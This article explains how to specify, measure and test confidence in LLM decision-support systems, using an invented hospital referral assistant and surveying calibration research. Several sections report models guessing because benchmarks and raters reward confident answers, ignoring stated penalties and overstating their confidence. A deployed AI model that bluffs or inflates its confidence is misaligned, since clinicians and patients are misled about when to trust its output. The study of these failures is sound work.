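# Designing and testing uncertainty in language-model decision-support systems

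## What uncertainty means in a decision-support system

A decision-support system is software that gives advice on a case while a person, or a rule that people have agreed on, makes the decision. Hospitals and banks have used such systems for decades, most of them built from hand-written rules or statistical scores. A newer kind uses a large language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text to produce more text, so it can read an ordinary letter and write a recommendation in prose. Because the prose is just as fluent when the recommendation is wrong, anyone who acts on the advice needs some further indication, in each case, of how likely it is to be wrong.

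A referral assistant will serve as an invented example. Family doctors write to a hospital about their patients, and the assistant marks each letter urgent or routine. The language model is only one part of the assistant. A pipeline of other components handles each letter before and after the model does. An input check tests whether the letter is legible and complete. A retrieval component fetches the hospital's guideline for the patient's symptoms, and a tool looks up the patient's recent blood results. The model uses the letter, the guideline and the results to propose a mark, with reasons. A verifier, which is a separate model or program, compares those reasons with the letter and the guideline. Finally, a gate either accepts the mark or sends the letter to a clinician.

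### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

The gate usually uses confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that the system gives as the probability that its answer is correct. Confidence doesn't measure how urgent the patient's case is, so the system can be equally confident, at 0.95, that one patient's case is "routine" and that another's is "urgent".

Calibration, one of two separate ways to judge confidence, is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. In a calibrated system, 80% of the judgments given a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from Dawid's 1982 work on forecasting. A weather forecaster meets a minimal standard if the average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter standard applies to each forecast value separately, so it should rain on about 30% of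 the days with a 30% forecast.

Even the stricter standard is easy to meet. Suppose a triage tool gets 80 of every 100 cases right and gives each one a confidence of 0.8. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help a clinician with time to check ten of the hundred choose which ten. Picking at random would catch two of the 20 errors on average. If the tool instead gave its 20 wrong answers the lowest scores, checking the ten lowest-scored cases would catch ten errors.

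The missing property is discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The tool that always reports 0.8 produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as ranking answers at random would give on average.

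The reverse failure exists too. A tool could attach 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.97 to all its wrong ones, which is flawless ranking and absurd overconfidence. That one is the easier to repair, because an engineer with enough checked cases can learn that 0.97 means "wrong" and rescale the numbers. No rescaling can put an order into scores that never had one. (Testers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE, while the Brier score reflects both properties at once.)

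### Where the uncertainty comes from

A clinician who sees a confidence of 0.6 can tell that the mark may well be wrong but not why, and the right response depends almost entirely on the reason.

A doctor's letter might say that a patient has "lost some weight since the last visit". The last visit may have been three weeks ago or two years ago, and the patient may or may not have been dieting, so two competent clinicians could mark the letter differently. Because the description is ambiguous, a better model would not help much, but calling the doctor would.

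A second letter is clear, but the patient has a rare inherited condition that makes an otherwise mild symptom dangerous. Neither the model's training text nor the hospital's guideline covers the condition. The uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so asking the doctor to rephrase the letter would not help. The assistant needs the right document or a specialist.

In a third case the letter is clear and the condition common, but the retrieval component has fetched a guideline that the hospital withdrew last year, or the lookup tool has returned another patient's blood results. The model may be highly confident, and its mark may follow correctly from the evidence it was given, but that evidence is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that noisy tools and changing environments add uncertainty that introspection on the model cannot estimate.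 Engineers have to catch these errors where they enter the system, for instance by checking the date on the guideline and the patient number on the blood test.

Statisticians have an older division, between aleatoric uncertainty (chance, which more knowledge would not remove) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance, which it would). The line between them shifts with what is known. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until somebody knows the coin's full physical state. The paper treats uncertainty as epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it, and "experiment" includes asking a question or looking something up. In a fourth referral, the letter is complete and the guideline current, yet a few patients with exactly these symptoms turn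 out to have a serious disease and most do not. That uncertainty is irreducible for an assistant that has only the letter, the guideline and the blood results, but not for one that can also request a scan.

The idea comes with a calculation. Write H for entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, x for the letter, Y for the correct mark and C for the reply to a clarifying question. The uncertainty that the question can be expected to remove is

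H(Y given x) − average over replies of H(Y given x and C).

For the weight-loss letter, suppose the model assigns 50% each to urgent and routine, which is an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose also that the doctor's two possible replies are equally likely, and that one would move "urgent" to 90% and the other to 10%. Either reply leaves about 0.47 bits, so the question reduces uncertainty by about 0.53 bits. For the rare-condition letter, the same question would leave the split at 50/50 and would not reduce uncertainty. Both letters start with the same total uncertainty, so a system that records only the total cannot distinguish them.

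Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize most research for calculating only the total and using it only to accept or reject answers. The criticism seems fair, but their framework is not a tested product. In practice, the language model often has to supply the probabilities in the sum, partly by simulating what the doctor might reply, so the calculation can be no better than those probabilities.

### Why a model does not supply good uncertainty by itself

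There is some reason to hope that models' confidence estimates are decent, at least for some kinds of question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, which found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and able to evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues examine what happens to this ability in training, in order to explain "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that models produce in a confident tone. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

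Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text. If its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve the match, so training tends to correct them. This leaves the model calibrated only in a weak sense, because the argument covers one cut-off in the model's probabilities, not every value. A model calibrated this way can still make errors. A person's birthday can't be deduced from other facts about them, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only spread its probability over possible dates. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

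Post-training, the second stage, turns this text predictor into an assistant and could teach it to say "I don't know". But developers choose and tune models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with probability p of being right scores an average of p points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

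Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and subtract t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer, while a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero. If the model's probability of being correct is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure should then decline, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while one that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is half a point.

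The mathematical argument is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of real models' overconfidence it explains. The paper's direct evidence on calibration is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. They show that on multiple-choice questions the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, and clearly less so afterwards. This evidence covers only one old model and one question format. Benchmark scores also may not be the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the people who rate answers during post-training. They often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Both mechanisms encourage overconfidence, so developers of a referral assistant can treat the model's tone as poor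 evidence that its answer is correct without knowing exactly how much each mechanism contributes.

Some researchers hold that hallucination is unavoidable. The *System Hallucination Scale* paper describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" to everything else. Their reply is more useful for decision support than the proof. A system that must answer every case will sometimes be wrong, but a hospital can build one that is allowed to leave some cases unanswered.

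### How often leading models guess

Models now differ enormously in this respect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with a benchmark of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, dropping questions that had become too easy or were public and adding new ones. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). The rate therefore measures how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to get right, not the share of all questions it got wrong.

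| Model | Effort setting | Rate | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | max | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | max | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | medium | 4% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% | December 2026 |

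The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), those for Opus and for Carbon at high effort from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the last two from the results page as of early December. Effort is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. "High" is the top setting for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so the gap between Argon and Astra is not due to Argon running below its maximum effort. Effort does seem to matter within a model, since Carbon guessed nearly three times as often at high as at medium.

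A low guessing rate does not make a model knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort led on accuracy, with 79% of questions right, and on the net score, with 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the firm's description suggests, then Fable got about 12% wrong and declined or half-answered about 9%, which puts its guessing rate above half. A hospital might still prefer Argon if a refusal takes a few minutes of a clinician's time and a wrong "routine" delays a patient's care by months.

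These numbers also become outdated quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, but it used the earlier question set, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 59% above. A "hallucination rate" from another source may measure something else. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. The 2% and 51% rates for the same model cannot be measuring the same thing. A clinician couldn't use either one to judge how far to trust a given mark on a given letter when the guideline and blood results are attached.

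### Why estimating uncertainty is not enough

Suppose the hospital picks its model well and obtains a decent confidence score. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the job is only partly done, because other components and people then reuse the score. They define an uncertainty signal as any recorded quantity that a later component or person treats as evidence of uncertainty, and they ask what happens to that signal after it is produced.

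The referral assistant could fail even if every component works as its makers intended. Suppose the retrieval component finds only a loosely matching guideline and records the poor match in a log that no other component reads. The model writes a fluent mark based on that guideline. The verifier correctly confirms that the reasons agree with the retrieved text and returns a high score, so the gate lets the mark stand. The record of the poor match was the one piece of evidence that should have stopped the referral, and it never reached the gate. A better estimate of the model's confidence would not have helped, and Xia and colleagues point out that later governance cannot restore a signal lost between components.

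They also observe that a signal can be good enough for one use but not another. Ranking letters for review requires only the right order. A gate needs scores that are reliable near the cut-off, a clinician needs something they can understand at a glance, and an auditor needs to know which cases the number covered. The tool that always reports 0.8 would work well for forecasting the number of errors next month, but it would be useless for a gate because it gives every case the same score.

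Xia and colleagues survey other people's work and reason from examples, but they do not measure how many errors a hospital would avoid by following their advice. Their argument rests on the logic of the pipeline, which is persuasive enough once there is more than one component. Under their advice, uncertainty is something to design, like the format of a patient number. Before choosing a method for producing a score, the hospital has to decide which component or person will use it and what they will do differently when it is low.

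## Setting requirements for the uncertainty

A hospital's requirement that its referral assistant "know when it is unsure" is reasonable but too vague to test. The hospital could instead require, to use invented figures, that at most 5% of the marks the gate accepts without review differ from the mark that two senior clinicians agree on, and that the gate send at most 30% of letters to review. Someone can then run the assistant on several hundred old letters that clinicians have already marked and check whether it meets both limits.

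### What the requirement has to settle

Here each score applies to the mark on one letter, which suits the gate because it accepts or rejects whole marks. A verifier checks single claims, so each claim needs its own score. If a mark rests on five claims, each 95% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. The hospital might also score whole cases. If the assistant marks a letter wrongly, asks the doctor a question and then marks the case correctly, it has made one error in two answers but got the case right.

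"Correct" needs a definition too. If the hospital scored marks against the patient's eventual diagnosis, it would count some appropriate marks as errors, because "urgent" can be the right mark for occasionally serious symptoms even when the patient turns out to be healthy. Scoring against two clinicians' marks avoids that, but it copies any mistake they share and leaves no right answer where they disagree. Dropping the letters they disagree on would probably remove the cases where the assistant's uncertainty matters most.

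An overall error limit can also hide the errors that people care about. If one letter in twenty were urgent, an assistant that marked everything "routine" would meet the 5% limit and miss every urgent patient. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found this problem with conformal prediction, a method that turns scores into sets of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. On records of truck parts, with an overall target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer for under 1% of the parts that had failed. Setting the cut-off separately for failed and sound parts raised this to about 90%. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, likewise point out that a system can meet its limit on average while one group of patients suffers far more errors, so the limit should hold within each group.

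Review capacity is easier to state because it is mostly arithmetic. The number of letters arriving per hour, times the share sent to review, must stay below the number of reviewers times the letters each can read in an hour, or the queue will keep growing. The requirement should also specify whether to relax the error limit or the capacity limit when the system can't meet both, so that staff don't have to decide under pressure.

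### An action for each kind of doubt

Abbas and colleagues list several forms that declining to answer can take: asking for missing information, retrieving another source, calling a more capable model, running a deterministic tool, requesting human review and blocking an irreversible action. They ask "Which escalation should follow which uncertainty?", which is a better question than the usual one of how often to refuse. For the referral assistant, the answer might look like this.

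| Source of the doubt | Example | Action | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous letter | Weight loss "since the last visit", no dates | Ask the doctor | Escalate to a clinician |
| Missing knowledge | Rare condition, not in the guideline | Retrieve another source | Escalate to a specialist |
| Suspect evidence | Withdrawn guideline, wrong patient's blood results | Verify date and patient number, fetch again | Abstain until someone corrects the record |
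| Limited ability | Good evidence, but the model still gets such letters wrong | Call a stronger model | Escalate to a clinician |
| Chance, given the evidence | Symptoms that are occasionally serious | Escalate to someone who can order a scan | Mark by an agreed rule |

Some experimental evidence supports matching actions to sources of uncertainty. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that labels each uncertain question as ambiguous, as exposing a gap in knowledge, or as both. It reports that for Llama3-8B, a small and now old model, clarification reduced average uncertainty by 37% on questions labelled ambiguous. The reduction was smaller on questions labelled as both and smallest on those labelled as knowledge gaps. The test is a little circular, because the researchers took the size of the reduction as evidence that the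 labels were right.

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) sorts questions by testing whether better documents or a clarification helps the model answer them. If the model fails with the right documents, the problem is ability. If it succeeds with those documents but fails with a poorer set, the problem is missing documents. If a clarification lets it answer correctly, the question was ambiguous. A hospital could run the same procedure on its test letters, but it would have to repeat it after changing models, because a letter too hard for one model may be easy for the next.

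Models don't reliably choose these actions unprompted. The six models tested in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) rarely asked for clarification or abstained by default. The pipeline therefore needs explicit points where the system halts until it gets the missing input, which Xia and colleagues call assistance gates. For example, if a letter carries two different patient numbers, the assistant should stop before it looks up any blood results.

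*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, presents abstaining as the basic response and asking good questions as the most sophisticated. This ordering is a poor guide to priorities, though it may be a fair history of the research. A patient can be worse off if the system asks a question that the doctor doesn't answer until Thursday than if it abstains and a clinician takes a quick look on Monday.

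### The cost rule

The 5% limit above is arbitrary. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives a rule for rejecting uncertain cases that lets a hospital derive its cut-off from the harm it assigns to an error and to a rejection. The paper is about pattern recognition, but the rule also applies to language models because it needs only a probability and those two values.

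Let p be the probability that a mark is correct, L the cost of an error that someone acts on, and c the cost of a review. Accepting the mark costs L(1 − p) on average. Reviewing it costs c, if the reviewer is always right. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

L(1 − p) < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

In the invented example, an error acted on costs 25 units and a review costs 4. The gate should accept when 25(1 − p) < 4, that is, when p is above 0.84. Values of 0.88 and 0.96 for p lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out with similar figures. The confidence score therefore only has to put each letter on the correct side of 0.84.

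Real reviewers make mistakes. If they err 5% of the time, a review costs 4 + 0.05 × 25 = 5.25 units on average, and the cut-off falls to 0.79. Accepting the mark on a letter at 0.80 costs 5 units on average, which is more than a perfect review but less than one with a 5% error rate. Each further percentage point of reviewer error lowers the cut-off by another point. The hospital should measure that error on the letters that the gate sends for review, which are likely to be harder than average.

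The penalty for sending a case to review can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule a separate review penalty for each case, so a letter that only a few specialists can judge would get a lower cut-off than one that any clinician can read.

Choosing the 25 is harder. Abbas and colleagues observe that the operator has an incentive to choose low figures, because they make more systems look acceptable. They want the cost of a failure to include the harm to everyone it affects, and they want operators to publish their figures with reasons. A hospital would then have to count the patient's lost months as well as the legal bill.

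The rule also assumes that p is a true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate cut-offs for each class. Such errors are the main practical worry for language models. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a stated penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty.

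Wang and colleagues then applied the cut-off outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models they list, which date from 2025. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty and averaged over penalties of 10 and above, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But because the models' stated confidence was too high, all ten still scored below zero, the score a system would get by never answering.

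*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models tested. Both this and the previous finding can be true, because a model may decline the questions it is least sure of and still decline far too few when the stakes rise. The cost rule therefore belongs in the gate, where engineers can check it, not in the prompt.

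### Cost rule or error target

A hospital that can't agree on how to weigh errors against rejections could instead fix the error rate among accepted marks and accept as many as that allows, or fix the share it accepts and minimize the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches, including Chow's, accept cases whose expected error is below a cut-off and differ only in where that cut-off is. Cases exactly at the cut-off may need a random draw, which matters when many share one score.

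That difference can be large. If 90 of 100 letters have a well-calibrated confidence of 0.99 and the other ten have 0.60, accepting all of them gives 4.9 errors on average, just inside a 5% limit. But each of the ten doubtful letters carries an expected cost of 25 × 0.4 = 10 units, and a review would cost 4. An error target allows low error rates on easy cases to offset high rates on hard ones. The cost rule would send all ten doubtful letters to review, but it doesn't cap the overall error rate, which could approach 16% if many letters had confidence just above 0.84.

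Cost rules suit frequent, roughly comparable errors that can be given a cost the people affected would accept. Franc and colleagues note that this cost is hard to set when errors and reviews come in different units, such as a missed cancer and ten minutes of a clinician's time. A fixed error target is better in those cases, and when a regulator has set one. If the number of reviewers can't change, the hospital may have to start from a fixed share of letters to review. Abbas and colleagues combine the approaches by assigning costs to harms where the cost is defensible and putting a hard limit on the probability of each of the others, so that savings elsewhere can't justify a severe harm. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't report a trial, but the combination seems right for referrals, with a cost cut-off for each letter and a separate limit on urgent patients marked "routine".

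Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much review saves, using conventional classifiers on tabular data, not language models. They tested seven classifiers on 15 datasets, including credit defaults and mammograms, and set the cost of a missed positive at 10 units and a false alarm at 1. Their system sent a case to review unless its conformal set contained exactly one answer. When a review cost 0.5 units, the average cost per case was 0.313 units, compared with 0.510 for a cost-tuned cut-off without review. The break-even cost of a review rose from 0.82 to 4.35 units as the cost of a missed positive rose from 5 to 50. Review reduced costs as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

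The direction of the result is believable, but its reported size is less so. The paper's summary table gives 0.340 for the tuned cut-off without review, not 0.510, and the cost of a review can't explain the difference because that method never uses review. The same table shows the cost-controlled system sending 72% of cases to people, which few hospitals could staff. The listed baselines also leave out Chow's rule with the two unequal error costs, which would have been the obvious comparison. With these costs, the rule would accept a negative answer only above 0.95 and a positive one above 0.5.

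### Scoring confidence by its consequences

A hospital often has to choose a model before it has settled its prices. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score for comparing models across many possible prices. It scores answers as Kalai and colleagues suggested for benchmarks, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error, and assumes that the system answers whenever its confidence s is at least the risk threshold t. Averaging over every t from 0 to 1 gives each answer a score of

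s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong,

where ln is the natural logarithm. BAS is the mean over all answers, and its expected value is highest when s equals the true probability of being right, so neither bluffing nor false modesty pays.

The logarithm heavily penalizes confident errors. A wrong answer at 0.5 confidence loses about 0.19 points, while one at 0.99 loses about 3.6, more than three right answers at 0.99 would earn. Too little confidence lowers the score much less, since a right answer at 0.01 still earns 0.01 points.

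Expected calibration error (ECE) has no such asymmetry, and the two measures can rank models differently. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. ECE ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 first, at 49.0%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 52.7%. BAS reversed their order, with −0.48 for R1 and −0.63 for V3.2, although the ECE gap is within the margins of error. Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium model are a clearer example. They had almost the same ECE, 68.1% and 68.8%, but BAS scores of −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave near-certain confidence to many more of its wrong answers. All twelve models had negative BAS scores, so each would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

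None of these models is current. BAS would score a wrong answer at full confidence as minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999. A different cap would change the totals of models that often output full confidence. BAS also averages over risk thresholds that a given hospital would never use, although a weighted version exists. Once the hospital has agreed on 25 and 4, it can add up the units on its own test letters.

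### Doubts that have no number

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quantification* that much professional doubt doesn't fit this scheme. They accept probabilities for some questions, such as a 70% chance of bacterial infection, but describe a harder case in which a patient visits often with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. A model could assign sensible probabilities to every medical condition and still miss what troubles the doctor, who has to decide what the visits mean, what to write in the record and whether a direct question would endanger the patient. Delacroix and colleagues call this hermeneutic uncertainty, where several readings of the situation are legitimate and more data may not settle which to act on. Part of it is ethical, because the values at stake are themselves open to argument. They also fear that professionals who work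 with scores all day will lose the ability to notice this kind of uncertainty.

The paper reports no experiment, so the fear about lost skills is a conjecture. The main objection doesn't depend on experimental evidence. Chow's rule uses the probability that an answer is correct, and a probability such as 0.84 has no meaning where competent people can't agree on what would count as correct.

A system can still put the doubt into words and send the case to a person. Delacroix and colleagues give an example: "This consultation pattern warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms". Flynn (2025), summarising the paper for the Royal Statistical Society, adds that a system could set out several plausible readings or signal that a choice is an ethical one. The hospital therefore needs another row in its table of actions for these cases, requiring escalation whatever the confidence.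 It can test this requirement by writing letters that contain such patterns and counting how many reach a clinician with the doubt stated. The count measures whether the assistant noticed the pattern; the doctor still makes the judgment.

The reply works only for doubts that somebody has listed. Delacroix and colleagues want doctors, ethicists and patient advocates to draw up the categories and keep revising them. This is slow and conflicts with the usual reason for buying such a system. Until a new kind of case is on the list, the gate will let it through on confidence alone, so clinicians also need the power to pull any letter for review, whatever its score.

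## Getting the model to state its confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works with any model that can follow an instruction, including commercial models whose internals are not public, and adds only a few words to the output. But the score is generated text, so it can overstate the answer's reliability as much as the surrounding prose can.

### Four ways of asking

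The referral assistant could give a mark and a numerical confidence in a single reply. It could give only the mark, then estimate in a second model call how likely that mark is to be right. It could list several candidate answers with a probability for each. Or it could pick a verbal grade, such as "likely" or "almost certain", for an engineer to convert into a number.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared all four. Most commercial models did not then reveal the probabilities they assigned to their own words, so researchers couldn't simply read them off. The study put about 2,800 questions to five models. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-3.5:

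| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 14.0% | 25.6% | 45.1% |
| Number with the answer | 6.8% | 23.4% | 38.9% |
| Number in a second call | 13.1% | 34.0% | 43.1% |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 5.4% | 6.5% | 20.3% |
| Verbal grade, converted by a survey of people | 6.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| Verbal grade, converted by measured accuracy | 5.8% | 6.4% | 12.5% |

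Asking the model for a number beat the sampling method in the first row, which surprised people at the time. Asking for four guesses helped much more on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where considering other possible answers makes people less overconfident. The extra guesses mostly lowered the numbers and barely improved how well they ranked the answers. On SciQ, a measure of how well the scores select which questions to answer rose only from 0.744 to 0.763.

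The last row gives words an unfair advantage over numbers, because the researchers converted each grade using the model's accuracy on questions whose answers they knew. When they corrected the plain numbers in a similar way, the SciQ error fell from 23.4% to 8.4%. All five models are now obsolete, and the benefit of stated confidence was uneven. On SciQ, Claude 1's stated numbers were worse calibrated than agreement among its samples.

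### A prompt for the referral assistant

With only two possible marks, "several candidate answers" means a probability for "urgent" and another for "routine". A prompt might read:

> Mark this referral "urgent" or "routine", using only the letter, the guideline and the blood results below. Suppose that two senior clinicians read the same documents and agree on a mark. Give the probability that they agree on "urgent" and the probability that they agree on "routine", as whole-number percentages that add up to 100. If the decision needs information that the documents lack, name it. Reply only with a JSON object with the keys "mark", "urgent", "routine" and "missing".

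JSON is a text format that software can read reliably. The prompt defines a correct mark in the same way as the hospital's test, so the model's probabilities and the test results at least refer to the same thing. Asking for both probabilities makes a reply such as "routine, 30%" easy to catch, because the mark should be the likelier of the two. The "missing" key lets the model flag an ambiguous letter without relying on a low number, and the pipeline can use it to decide whether to contact the doctor. The prompt leaves out the cut-off of 0.84, which belongs in the gate.

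The choice of scale affects how useful the model's stated confidence is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that three values made up between 78% and 92% of replies on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The models still preferred round numbers when the scale had odd endpoints. A scale of 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better, relative to how accurate the models were. Because replies clump, most cut-offs for the gate are equivalent. If the assistant only replies 85, 90 or 95, then cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.84 accept the same letters, and moving the cut-off from 0.84 to 0.86 could send a third of them to review at once. The hospital should try both scales on its own letters before choosing one.

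Some replies will contain no usable number because the model declines, breaks the format or gives probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Two studies from 2026 treated such replies in opposite ways. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored every refusal or unreadable reply to their four-option questions as a random answer given with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving these replies out would inflate the scores of models that refuse hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) dropped unreadable replies and 54 others in which the model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered usably, which left 86 of the 230 in their logic test. If hard questions cause more unusable replies, those 86 are easier than the original 230.

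The first policy is better for testing the assistant. With two marks, a random answer has 50% confidence and a squared error of 0.25 whichever mark is right. That value is only for comparing models on old letters. In live use, a reply without a usable number should go to a clinician, after at most one automatic retry, and count towards the 30% of letters that the gate may send to review. Filling in a default number instead is dangerous. If the default is the average score, say 0.9, every refusal passes the gate without review.

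### How good the numbers are

ConfidenceBench, a benchmark from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests stated confidence fairly directly. It has 200 private questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of specific words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, giving an answer letter and a probability in one reply. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

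The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. The fifteen models scored between 0.103 and 0.367, and five did worse than the random guesser. Even a model that is usually right can do worse, because a wrong answer at 95% confidence adds about 0.90 to the total, while a wrong answer at 25% adds only 0.06.

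However, the honest guesser is an easy baseline to beat. A harder one is a system that always states its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence, which gives a Brier score of a(1 − a). The last column below compares some of the models with this harder baseline.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
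| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score, but more of Gemini's result came from its higher accuracy, and Opus's stated confidence improved more on the constant baseline. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than giving 69% for every answer. Flash-Lite was a recent model when it was tested, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Within each generation, the larger model did better than the smaller one.

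All fifteen models have since been superseded, GPT-5 by the GPT-6 series, Claude Opus 4.6 by Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 by Gemini 4. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often, while the volunteer got 28% of them right. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than intended. The researchers count this as harmless underconfidence, which is fair enough for deployment, but a quarter of the benchmark may not measure what it should.

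Michael and colleagues studied how models' confidence changes with the difficulty of the question. They preregistered the study, meaning they filed their plan before collecting the data, and put six sets of questions to 11 models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Most of this overconfidence came from hard questions. On easy science and reading questions, the models were usually underconfident.

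LifeEval is a set of questions designed to vary only in difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the stated probability can be compared with an exact value. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Their stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but by much less than the true probability did. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard–easy effect.

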